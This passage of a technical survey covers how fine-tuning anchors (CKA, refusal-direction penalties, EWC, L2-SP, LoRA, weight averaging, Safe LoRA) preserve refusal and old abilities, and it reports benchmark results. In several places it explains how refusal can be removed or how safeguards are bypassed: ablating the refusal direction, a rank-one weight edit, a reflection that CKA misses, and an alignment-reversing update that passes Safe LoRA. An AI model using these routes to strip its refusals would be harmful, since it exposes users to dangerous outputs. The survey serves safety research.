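Squared distance also penalises rotations of the hidden states, even when the later layers rotate to match and the outputs stay the same. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) ignores such rotations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare neural networks, including networks trained from different starting points. Put the anchor's hidden states for $n$ inputs in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the trained model's in $Y$, and subtract the average row from each. Then

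$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each model implies a table of similarities between every pair of inputs, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. It runs from 0 to 1, and rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling the hidden states leaves it unchanged.

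Some other similarity measures give the same result after any invertible linear transformation of the hidden states. Kornblith and colleagues showed that these measures cannot measure similarity meaningfully when the hidden states have more dimensions than there are inputs. With so few inputs, a linear map can turn almost any set of hidden states into any other.

CKA is useful for finding where a model has changed, but it can miss the loss of a small, important feature. Suppose four requests have hidden states $(a, b) = (±0.2, ±3)$, with $a = 0.2$ for the two harmful requests and $a = -0.2$ for the two harmless ones. If training reverses the sign of $a$ for every request and leaves the later layers unchanged, the model complies with harmful requests and refuses harmless ones. CKA is still exactly 1, because the change is a reflection, which does not affect CKA. If training instead sets $a$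 to zero for every request, the model can no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, yet CKA is 0.99999 because the much larger variation in $b$ dominates the calculation. The squared distance per request is 0.16 in the first case and 0.04 in the second, which is small but nonzero, so the optimiser can reduce it.

When fine-tuning starts, the model's later layers already depend on particular directions in the hidden states. Rotating the hidden states is harmless only if those layers change to match, and CKA does not measure whether they do.

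### Holding a few directions still

A developer who knows which directions matter can penalise movement along those alone. For refusal, the usual method is to average the hidden states for many harmful requests, subtract the average for harmless ones, and scale the difference to length one. The result is a *refusal direction* $r$. Adding it to the hidden states tends to make a model refuse, and removing it tends to make the model comply, so the direction does more than accompany refusal. The penalty is then

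$$\left(r\cdot(h_{\text{trained}} - h_{\text{anchor}})\right)^2$$

In the two-coordinate example $r = (1, 0)$, so the penalty is zero for the harmless change and still 0.16 for the reversal. In a model whose hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, the penalty restrains one dimension and leaves the other 3,583 free. An honesty direction could be constructed the same way from honest and dishonest answers, but the experiments described here concern refusal and emergent misalignment.

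In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested ProCon, a penalty that limits changes in each hidden state's component along $r$ at every layer. They trained three chat models on 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 ordinary dialogues. The refusal direction moved most in the first pass through the data, so they also tried a strong penalty early in training followed by none, and a version that added 1,000 safety examples. The table gives the average attack success rate across six sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks. An attack counts as successful if the answer contains no standard refusal phrase.

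| Model | Before fine-tuning | No penalty | Constant penalty | Strong early penalty | Strong early penalty and safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 61% | 29% | 20% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 71% | 63% | 38% | 9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 19% | 69% | 36% | 34% | 18% |

Task accuracy stayed within about a point of plain fine-tuning throughout. On Llama 3, the constant penalty hardly helped, and much of the final improvement came only with the safety examples. On Llama 2, safety examples without the penalty gave 35%, so combining the two worked better than either alone. Du and colleagues did not report results for safety examples alone on the other two models. A rival method combined with the same safety examples reached 11% on Llama 3 and 21% on Qwen2, not far behind ProCon.

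Protecting a single direction may not be enough to preserve refusal. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) extracts several refusal directions at each layer and penalises any change within the space they span. It freezes the model's weights and trains small modules that edit its hidden states. In a stress test with ten harmful training examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 70.5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench after fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices, and with 0.85% after fine-tuning with RefusalGuard. Editing hidden states without the penalty also weakened refusal quickly, so the editing modules alone do not explain the protection.

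Penalizing changes to even a small part of the hidden state can still lower accuracy on general tasks. In Asif and Amiri's tests of two models on three general benchmarks, accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower than with LoRA, though they call the loss of usefulness modest. On school mathematics, for example, Llama scored 67%, compared with 76% with LoRA.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, chose directions by their effect on behaviour. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. From tens of thousands of features in layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they picked 20 that could both cause misaligned answers in the original model and reduce them in a misaligned one. Their penalty is one-sided. For a feature that promotes misalignment, it is

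$$\max\left(0,\; z_{\text{trained}} - z_{\text{anchor}}\right)^2$$

where $z$ is the feature's strength, so training can weaken the feature freely but pays for strengthening it. For features that misaligned training weakens, the sign is reversed.

They then trained the model to give bad financial advice, aiming to keep that narrow behaviour without letting it spread. Without the penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated test prompts were misaligned. A very strong penalty cut this to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. A more moderate penalty on the same 20 features reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of training data. Incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the trained task fell by 4.1% in relative terms. Penalising random features did not work, and penalising the features that had changed most worked only partly, which supports choosing directions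 by their effects rather than by how much they change.

### Training can go around the constraint

Training can use any direction or layer the penalty leaves free to learn the new task, but it can also use them to produce the behaviour the penalty was meant to prevent. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It returned even when they froze every layer after layer 20, so changes in later layers were not necessary. Restoring the anchor's hidden state at layer 20 during generation removed the misalignment, so the harmful signal was passing through the penalised layer, apparently along directions outside the 20 directions chosen for the penalty. When they searched again, they found new features with some control over the behaviour, and adding these to the penalty kept misalignment lower. Penalising the whole hidden state at that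 layer would leave fewer ways around the penalty, but it would also resist more of the changes the task needs.

The behaviour can also change through layers that are not penalised. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, trained Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples. To choose layers, they used CKA to compare how much each layer's hidden states changed on harmful and harmless requests. They then penalised movement along a direction that separates refusing from complying. In the 7-billion-parameter model, penalising layers 15 to 19 was enough. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the penalty nearly eliminated average movement in layers 20 to 26, but the shift persisted in later layers and safety did not recover. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 fixed this.

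| Model | Measure | Before fine-tuning | No penalty | Final penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmful answers | 10.0% | 20.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Graduate-level science | 29.7% | 28.6% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful answers | 13.3% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Graduate-level science | 33.3% | 35.7% | 31.3% |

The penalty restored refusal but lowered scores on science questions by 3 to 4 points compared with plain fine-tuning. Results on competition mathematics were too noisy to show a clear drop. The evidence is also narrow, because reasoning training weakened safety while preserving reasoning only at these two sizes, and not in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model or two other model families. Zhu and colleagues did not compare their penalty with other defences.

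A direction fixed in advance may also become less relevant as the model changes. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can move the layer and token position at which the refusal direction is found. The original direction may still be useful, since adding it at the new layer made a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on medical data more resistant to an automated jailbreak. A developer might therefore be able to keep the direction but have to update where the penalty applies.

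### Preserving components instead of hidden states

Another approach is to ask whether fine-tuning preserves a task's *circuit*, the parts of the model that carry out the task. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) compared circuits after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and after reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then trained the resulting model further with a variant of GRPO that had no KL penalty. In each model, they searched for the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, that mattered for answering chemistry questions. They replaced heads' activations with those from altered questions and looked for a small set of heads whose replacement could change the answer.

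The original circuit had 297 heads. The SFT model's circuit kept about 52% of them, and the reinforcement learning model's kept about 68%. In the training runs that reached high task scores, the figures were 59% for SFT and 72.5% for reinforcement learning after two passes through the data. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also report that the reinforcement learning model retained more of its earlier abilities, even though its KL divergence from the original was larger. If this holds up, a model can move further from the original in output space while keeping more of the original circuit.

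The overlap figures need to be compared with chance, because the original circuit contains just over half of the model's 576 heads and even a random set would share many of them. A random circuit the size of the SFT model's, about 265 heads, would contain 46% of the original circuit, and a random circuit of 296 heads would contain 51%. The SFT result is only 6 points above chance, compared with 17 for reinforcement learning. It would also help to know how well two searches on the same unchanged model agree. Because the reinforcement learning started from the SFT model, its higher overlap may mean that it restored heads to the circuit rather than preserved them. The study covers one model and examines only attention heads. Its circuits are for chemistry questions, so they may not be the ones that support the abilities the model retained.

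### Matching features of generated text to the data

Hidden states can also help with a weakness of output penalties, which treat a change of wording like a change of meaning. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, use them to compare texts. Their method, *energy-based fine-tuning* (EBFT), keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and uses its hidden states as a description $\phi$ of any prompt and continuation. For each prompt $c$, the loss is

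$$\left\|\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi}[\phi(c,\hat y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{data}}[\phi(c,y)]\right\|^2$$

The first average is over text that the trained model writes, and the second is over text in the training data. The loss therefore uses the frozen model to measure how similar the trained model's text is to its target, the training data. Unlike LDIFS, it does not directly penalize changes in the trained model's own hidden states.

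The trained model writes several short continuations of each prompt, and the software computes their features at a quarter, half and three quarters of the frozen model's depth. The reward is higher when a continuation resembles the real one and lower when it resembles the model's other attempts. Lowering the reward for similar attempts discourages the model from repeating a single safe answer.

Jelassi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on programming questions. EBFT solved 54.8% of test problems, compared with 48.3% for SFT and 53.5% for RLVR, even though EBFT was trained without checking whether the code worked. All the training code was in Python. On eight other languages, the starting model scored 50.6%, SFT lowered this to 46.5%, and EBFT raised it to 52.4%. Replacing the frozen network's weights with random ones hurt performance only modestly, so it is unclear how much of the benefit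 depends on features that capture meaning.

Jelassi and colleagues add a separate KL penalty towards the starting model only in their theory. With this penalty, the best policy has the same exponential form as in reinforcement learning, with a weighted sum of features in place of the reward. They left the penalty out of their experiments, so the improvement on other programming languages came without an explicit anchor penalty.

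## What does a limit on weight changes preserve?

Measuring distance in weight space requires only a saved copy of the anchor's weights, with no need to run the anchor on any text. A limit on this distance also applies to every input, because a model uses the same weights for all of them. But weight distance is a poor guide to behaviour, as the stress test by Lu and colleagues showed. The methods below try to fix this by penalising some weight changes more than others, or by ruling some out.

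### Distance from the starting weights

The simplest penalty is $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$, where $\theta_0$ is the anchor's weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) named it L2-SP, for "starting point", in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*. It resembles ordinary weight decay, $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, which is routinely used against overfitting, but weight decay pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards a model worth preserving.

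If the new task's loss is roughly quadratic, the two penalties have simple solutions. Take a direction in weight space in which the loss has curvature $c$ (strictly, an eigenvector of its matrix of second derivatives). Suppose the anchor has the value $w_0$ there and the new task alone would choose $w^*$. Then training ends at

$$\text{L2-SP: } \frac{c\,w^* + \alpha w_0}{c+\alpha} \qquad\qquad \text{weight decay: } \frac{c\,w^*}{c+\alpha}$$

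With $w_0 = 2$, $w^* = 3$ and $\alpha = 0.09$, the results are as follows.

| Curvature of the new task's loss | L2-SP | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

The choice of penalty hardly matters for directions in weight space that strongly affect the new task. Along directions that barely affect it, L2-SP keeps the weights near their pretrained values, while weight decay shrinks them nearly to zero, even though an old ability may depend on them.

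Li and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers on four smaller datasets, then put the original final layer back without retraining it and tested the models on the original task. Accuracy dropped by 14 to 24 points with weight decay and by 4 to 5 points with L2-SP. L2-SP also scored 1 to 5 points higher than weight decay on the new tasks. Its advantage on new tasks depends on how useful the anchor's features are for those tasks. On image datasets chosen to be unlike the original training data, *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) found L2-SP worse than weight decay.

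Weight decay is still common in reinforcement learning on language models. *CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of forgetting in models that handle images and text, found that removing weight decay modestly improved retention. The effect would probably be small because AdamW, the usual optimiser, shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay coefficient. Over 600 steps, with a learning rate of 0.000005 and a coefficient of 0.1, this shrinks each weight by at most 0.03%.

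*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares L2-SP with mixing alignment data into the new training data. Llama-2-7B, first trained on Orca, a set of general instructions with answers by GPT-4, served as the aligned model. L2-SP kept the loss on Orca low during further training, but the model learned less of the new task than it did with mixed data. The experiment measured "safety" as loss on general instructions, so it provides no direct evidence about refusals.

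Chen and colleagues also prove that the alignment loss can rise by at most $L\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance the weights may move and $L$ is a bound on how steeply that loss changes near the anchor. A small $\varepsilon$ therefore guarantees little protection if $L$ is large. A developer would do better to identify the directions in which the loss is steep and penalize movement along them.

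### How a weight change becomes a KL divergence

The Fisher matrix measures that steepness for the output distribution. Let $p_0$ be the anchor's distribution over answers and $p_\Delta$ the distribution after adding $\Delta$ to the weights. By definition,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\Delta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0}\left[\ln p_\Delta(y) - \ln p_0(y)\right]$$

For a small $\Delta$, the difference in brackets is approximately $g(y)^\top\Delta + \frac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H(y)\Delta$, where $g$ and $H$ hold the first and second derivatives of $\ln p(y)$ with respect to the weights, taken at the anchor. Probabilities always sum to one, so the average of $g$ over the anchor's answers is zero and the first term vanishes. Differentiating that same identity again shows that the average of $H$ is minus the average of $gg^\top$. This gives

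$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\Delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0}\left[g(y)\,g(y)^\top\right]$$

With many prompts, $F$ is the average over them, so it depends on the choice of anchor inputs. Reverse KL has the same approximation.

In a model with two weights and $F = \mathrm{diag}(100,\ 0.01)$, moving the first weight by 0.1 gives a penalty of $\frac{1}{2}\times 100\times 0.1^2 = 0.5$ nats. Moving the second by 3 gives a smaller penalty, $\frac{1}{2}\times 0.01\times 3^2 = 0.045$ nats. Plain squared distance reverses this order, with a penalty 900 times as large for the second move as for the first.

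The approximation drops all terms beyond the second order, and these grow quickly as the weights move. If a single weight sets the log-odds of refusal in the earlier model, which refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, the Fisher value is $0.99\times 0.01 = 0.0099$. When refusals fall to 98%, the log-odds change by 0.70 and the approximation gives 0.0024 nats, against a true forward KL of 0.0031. When they fall to 50%, the log-odds change by 4.6 and the approximation gives 0.10 nats, against a true forward KL of 0.64 and reverse KL of 1.61. A penalty built on the Fisher matrix would therefore be about a sixth of the forward KL and a fifteenth of the reverse KL when the model loses half its refusals.

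The error is worse for a model that is more likely to refuse. If the probability of refusal falls from 99.99% to 50%, the approximation gives 0.004 nats, while the true forward KL is 0.69. A small push barely changes the output of a very confident model, so the Fisher value is tiny even if a large push would change the output a lot.

Real training runs move that far. Kumar and colleagues derived a radius within which the quadratic formula stays accurate to a chosen tolerance, and found that their reinforcement learning runs left that radius within about 120 of their 600 steps.

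### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, turned the approximation into a penalty called elastic weight consolidation (EWC):

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_{ii}\left(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i}\right)^2$$

The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task. The justification comes from Bayes' rule. What the old data imply about the weights becomes the prior for the new task, and the method approximates that prior with a bell curve centred on the old weights, with $F$ setting how narrow it is.

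EWC keeps only the diagonal of $F$, because the full matrix for a model with 7 billion weights would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. This leaves out how weights act together. Suppose two weights each have a Fisher value of 1 and the entry linking them is 0.9. The full formula gives a penalty of 1.9 nats for raising both weights by 1, and 0.1 nats for raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1. EWC gives a penalty of 1 nat in both cases.

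Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits, then trained it on a series of further tasks, each using the same digits with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed way. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. A penalty of equal strength on every weight preserved the first task but left too little freedom to learn the next, while EWC preserved the earlier tasks and still allowed new learning. On ten Atari games in sequence, a network trained with EWC learned several, while plain training never retained more than one, though EWC fell short of ten separately trained networks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested the Fisher estimate by adding noise only to weights it rated irrelevant. This noise should have had no effect, but it hurt the score as much as noise that was merely scaled down for important weights, which showed that the estimate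 understated how much some weights mattered.

Different implementations of "the Fisher" may compute different quantities. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) lists four, including an average over the answers the model would give and a version that uses only the answers in the training data. For the model that refuses 99% of the time, averaging over its own answers gives 0.0099. If the training data contain only refusals, the version that uses those answers gives $(1-0.99)^2 = 0.0001$, which is 99 times smaller. A developer who copies $\lambda$ from one implementation to another could therefore end up with almost no penalty.

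Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, blame this shrinkage for EWC's poor performance. They reverse the sign of every score when computing the importance values. In the refusal example, this lowers the probability of the correct answer to 0.01 and raises the importance value from 0.0001 to $(1-0.01)^2 = 0.98$. They report large improvements over EWC in image classification and in instruction tuning of models that handle images. The reversed quantity no longer approximates a KL divergence. It gives the most protection where the model is most confident in the correct answer, which may suit refusals better than the Fisher matrix does, but they did not test it on refusals.

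EWC also needs an extra pass over old data to compute $F$. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) avoids this by reusing the running average of squared gradients that common optimisers already store. It reports slightly better results with this average than with the Fisher matrix in three continual-learning set-ups.

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treated safety training as the old task and a customer's data as the new one. It tested six methods, including EWC, on models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma families, using harmless data and data with harmful examples mixed in. The methods consistently gave lower attack success rates than plain fine-tuning. The best, dark experience replay, stores some dangerous requests with the aligned model's output scores and penalises departures from those scores. This makes it an output penalty with anchor inputs picked for safety, rather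 than a limit on weight changes.

EWC can also fail badly. In one run by Kumar and colleagues, training a model on medical images with EWC lowered its score on a document-reading test from 64.4 to 3.8. They attribute the drop to a Fisher matrix that was computed once and used long after it had stopped being accurate.

### Protecting the weights that moved most

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, developed a relative of EWC that needs fewer computing resources while testing the popular claim that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than SFT. They suspected that earlier tests were too easy. One had used datasets released two to seven years before the model, so pretraining might already have covered the material. Their benchmark, MRCL, has five tasks from datasets released between May and October 2025: medical images, route-finding,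 geometry, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts. They chose tasks on which a Qwen3-VL model, before fine-tuning, did poorly and gave the correct answers low probability.

They trained Qwen3-VL models on the tasks one after another without returning to earlier data. In the table, "learned" is the accuracy on each task right after training on it, averaged over the five tasks, and "kept" is the average accuracy on all five once all the training is done. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that computes its updates from whole answers instead of single tokens, and CPO is the new method.

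| Method | 2B learned | 2B kept | 4B learned | 4B kept | 8B learned | 8B kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.5 | 35.3 | 62.8 | 40.3 | 62.6 | 42.6 |
| GRPO | 55.9 | 44.3 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 66.1 | 56.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 48.8 | 42.3 | 58.7 | 52.2 | – | – |
| GSPO | 64.7 | 49.9 | 70.1 | 55.9 | 69.4 | 55.6 |
| CPO | 65.3 | 53.8 | 69.7 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 67.5 |

SFT lost 20 to 23 points between learning and the end of the sequence, while GRPO and GSPO lost 9 to 15. Reinforcement learning therefore caused less forgetting, but still a good deal. The comparison is a little uneven because SFT trained on bare answers, while the reinforcement learning runs reasoned before answering. The KL penalty reduced learning at both model sizes where it was tried, and improved the final score only at 4B.

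Their explanation is that GRPO measures KL on the current task's prompts, while forgetting happens on the old ones. They prove a bound on the change in expected reward on an old task:

$$\left|\eta_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \eta_{\text{old}}(\pi)\right| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}}$$

Here $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, and $\bar{D}$ is the average forward KL per token on the old task's prompts, measured on answers the anchor generates. The proof takes three steps. Expected rewards under two distributions differ by at most $B$ times the total variation distance between the distributions, which is the most their probabilities for any set of answers can differ. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. The KL over whole answers is the sum of the KLs at each token, which equals $H\bar{D}$.

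The guarantee is strict but useful only when the KL is very small. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a KL of 0.02 nats per answer means that accuracy can change by at most 10 points. At 2 nats per answer, the bound reaches 100 points and guarantees nothing. For an answer of 2,048 tokens, the maximum in these experiments, 2 nats is only about 0.001 nats per token. A small KL on old prompts ensures retention, but a large one does not imply forgetting.

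Computing $\bar{D}$ takes old prompts, which the developer may no longer have, so Luo and colleagues replace it with the Fisher approximation. They then replace the Fisher values with something cheaper still, the distance each weight moved while the model was learning the old task. After each task, *continual policy optimization* (CPO) takes the weights that moved most in each matrix and adds them to a protected set $S$. During the next task it adds the penalty

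$$\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}\left|\theta_k - \tilde\theta_k\right|$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the model at the end of the previous task. The anchor therefore moves forward once per task. At 4B and 8B, each task adds 2.5% of the weights, so over 90% were still free when the last task began. At 2B each task adds 10%.

The case for using movement as a stand-in is weaker than the derivation suggests. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, where a weight with larger gradients moves further, but the experiments used AdamW, which divides each weight's update by the typical size of its gradients and so removes much of that difference. An ablation at 4B gives better support. Protecting the weights that had moved most gave a final accuracy of 67.3, while protecting random weights gave 56.2, about the same as GSPO's 55.9.

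Using the absolute value also matters, since penalizing squared changes instead gave a final accuracy of only 57.4. A squared penalty resists each change in proportion to its size, so it hardly limits small changes, and many of these can add up. An absolute-value penalty resists changes of any size equally and leaves most protected weights almost unchanged. This comparison may depend on the strength chosen for each penalty.

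CPO worked much less well in the smallest model, which still lost 11.5 points, than in the larger ones, which lost about 2. The 2B model reached 68% on route-finding with GSPO but dropped to 21% by the end, and with CPO it finished at 24%. In the larger models, route-finding accounts for more than half of CPO's lead over GSPO. With CPO, the 4B model's average on eleven outside benchmarks rose from 59.5 before training to 64.3, mostly through mathematics and document reading, but its accuracy on questions about real-world photographs fell from 68.2 to 49.4. Luo and colleagues did not include EWC or LoRA in their main comparison. When Kumar and colleagues adapted CPO to a single task, an 8B model lost 65% of its score on the worst-affected benchmark.

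### Low-rank adapters restrict the form of the change

LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The update depends on at most eight directions of the layer's input and changes at most eight directions of its output. LoRA has no penalty term, and its formula doesn't limit the update's size or which directions it uses.

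A rank-eight update is more than enough to remove refusal. Let $r$ be the refusal direction, with length one. Subtracting $r\,(r^\top W_0)$ from a matrix $W_0$ that writes into the hidden state stops it from writing anything along $r$, and this change has rank one. Doing the same to every such matrix removes the direction from the model. In Asif and Amiri's stress test, LoRA training on only a handful of harmful examples did similar damage, though the weight changes may have been different.

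The evidence on general abilities is mixed. Kumar and colleagues trained two small models on medical images and measured each model's largest relative loss on any of ten other benchmarks. For Gemma 4 E2B, the largest loss was 12% with LoRA and 48% with GSPO, a reinforcement learning method. For InternVL3.5-1B, it was at least 25.6% with LoRA. They also note that LoRA did not always learn the new task as well as reinforcement learning did, and learning less gives a model less opportunity to forget.

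### Averaging the old and new weights

A developer can also train without any limit and pull the weights back afterwards:

$$\theta_a = (1-a)\,\theta_0 + a\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

WiSE-FT, a method from 2022, does this for image classifiers. One training run yields a range of models, so the developer can choose $a$ by testing them, and the chosen model takes no more compute to run than the original.

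The quadratic approximations explain why a middle value can be a good compromise. Keeping a share $a$ of the weight change leaves $a^2$ of the KL divergence. If the tuned model is at the minimum of a quadratic task loss, this also keeps $1-(1-a)^2$ of the improvement. At $a = 0.5$, the averaged model has a quarter of the KL divergence and three quarters of the improvement. When the task loss curves equally in all directions, L2-SP also ends on the line between the starting and tuned weights, with $a = c/(c+\alpha)$.

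Averaging works only between models whose weights correspond. In the earlier example of two hidden units swapping places, the weight vectors (3, −1, 2, 5) and (−1, 3, 5, 2) compute the same function, but their average, (1, 1, 3.5, 3.5), computes $7\sigma(x)$. If $\sigma$ replaces negative inputs with zero, both originals output 5 at $x = -1$ and the average outputs 0. Models fine-tuned from the same anchor seldom have this problem, although the path between them can still leave the region where the quadratic approximation holds. In a route-finding test, Kumar and colleagues found that WiSE-FT reduced the forgetting caused by reinforcement learning but also lost some of what the model had learned.

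RLHF can damage a model's earlier abilities, an effect researchers call the *alignment tax*. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF is one way to reduce this damage. Using the earlier model as the anchor works against safety training, however, because it also moves the model back towards the behaviour that RLHF was meant to change. By contrast, averaging a customer's fine-tuned model with the aligned model moves it towards refusal.

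Some merging methods choose one change for each weight instead of averaging the changes. MagMax, another of the six methods that Alssum and colleagues tested, computes how far each weight has moved from the base model after safety training and again after the customer's training. It keeps the larger of the two changes and scales the result. MagMax also lowered attack success compared with plain fine-tuning, though dark experience replay did better.

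### Projecting the update onto alignment directions

Safe LoRA (2024) corrects a LoRA update without safety data, using the weights of the aligned model and the base model it came from. In each layer, the difference between their weight matrices shows which directions alignment training changed. The method projects the update onto those directions and replaces the update with the projection where the two differ too much.

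Suppose alignment changed a layer along only one direction, and a LoRA update moves the layer by 3 along that direction and by 4 at right angles to it. The update has length 5 and its projection onto the alignment direction has length 3, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. If the developer requires a cosine of at least 0.7, Safe LoRA keeps only the projection.

An update of −3 along the same direction would be treated the same way, although it undoes part of the alignment. An update that exactly reversed alignment training would lie entirely within the permitted directions, so it would pass unchanged. Ordinary task data may never produce such an update, but a dataset that rewards compliance with harmful requests pushes the weights in that direction.

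*AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) treats these directions in almost the opposite way. It splits a LoRA update into a part that matters for alignment and a part at right angles to it, then applies a Fisher-weighted penalty to the alignment part and a separate stability penalty to the rest. The paper also suggests that refusal often lies in regions of low curvature. If so, Fisher weighting would penalize changes to refusal only lightly, as in the example of the confident refuser, and the protection would depend on how well the method identifies the alignment part.

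*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that limiting only weights or only hidden states is not enough to preserve safety, so it limits both. A weight limit covers untested inputs, while a limit on hidden states can respond directly when a small weight change starts to weaken refusal.

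## Which distance best predicts what a model forgets?

A model can lose an old ability while moving only a small distance in outputs, hidden states or weights, but one of these distances may still predict forgetting better than the others in ordinary training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this in *RL's Razor* by fine-tuning models many times with different methods and settings, then comparing the forgetting in each run with how far the model had moved by each measure. Forward KL from the starting model, measured on the new task's inputs, predicted forgetting best. If this holds generally, a developer can estimate forgetting without any old data.

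### The comparison of predictors

They began with full-sized models, training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot controller on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models, some with reinforcement learning (a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and no KL penalty) and some with SFT. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers. When the models were equally good at the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning had lost almost none of their earlier ability, while those trained with SFT had lost a good deal, most sharply after mathematics training.

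Reinforcement learning on language models takes too much compute for a thorough comparison of predictors, so Shenfeld and colleagues compared them on a three-layer network. In its task, ParityMNIST, the network is shown a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They trained the network on 500 digits and 500 pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. They made about 500 measurements for each fine-tuning method, including several checkpoints from the same run. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting a quadratic function of each measure explains (R²).

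| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Straight-line distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Hidden-state change, straight-line distance | 0.55 |
| Hidden-state change, sum of absolute changes | 0.52 |

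The output measures all used the new task's images, while the Fisher matrix came from the old task's images. Its middling score is surprising because the quadratic formula approximates forward KL on the old task's images. The network may have moved too far for the approximation to hold, as happened in Kumar and colleagues' runs.

For the language models, forward KL on the new task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. They published the full comparison of measures only for the small network, so it is unclear whether forward KL would also beat the others in a language model. They also compared the language models' representations on random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a variant of CKA. The reinforcement learning model had a similarity to the original of 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, although the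 two were about equally good at the new task.

### Training on the closest correct labels

Another experiment with the small network changed the distance deliberately. Suppose that for an even digit the starting network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.18, and the odd labels share the remaining 0.10. A network that always answers 0 and one that spreads its answers evenly over the five even labels are both perfectly accurate, but the first has a reverse KL of $-\ln 0.18 = 1.71$ nats from the starting network, and the second only $\ln(0.2/0.18) = 0.11$ nats.

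Shenfeld and colleagues computed the closest perfectly accurate distribution for every image and drew training labels from it. SFT on these "oracle" labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on labels from a network already trained with reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as that network had shown. Supervised training therefore does not have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning, and the choice of target answers strongly affects how much is forgotten. But the oracle labels require less change of every kind, so the weights and hidden states probably moved less too. The experiment shows that a closer target reduces forgetting, but it does not isolate KL as the cause.

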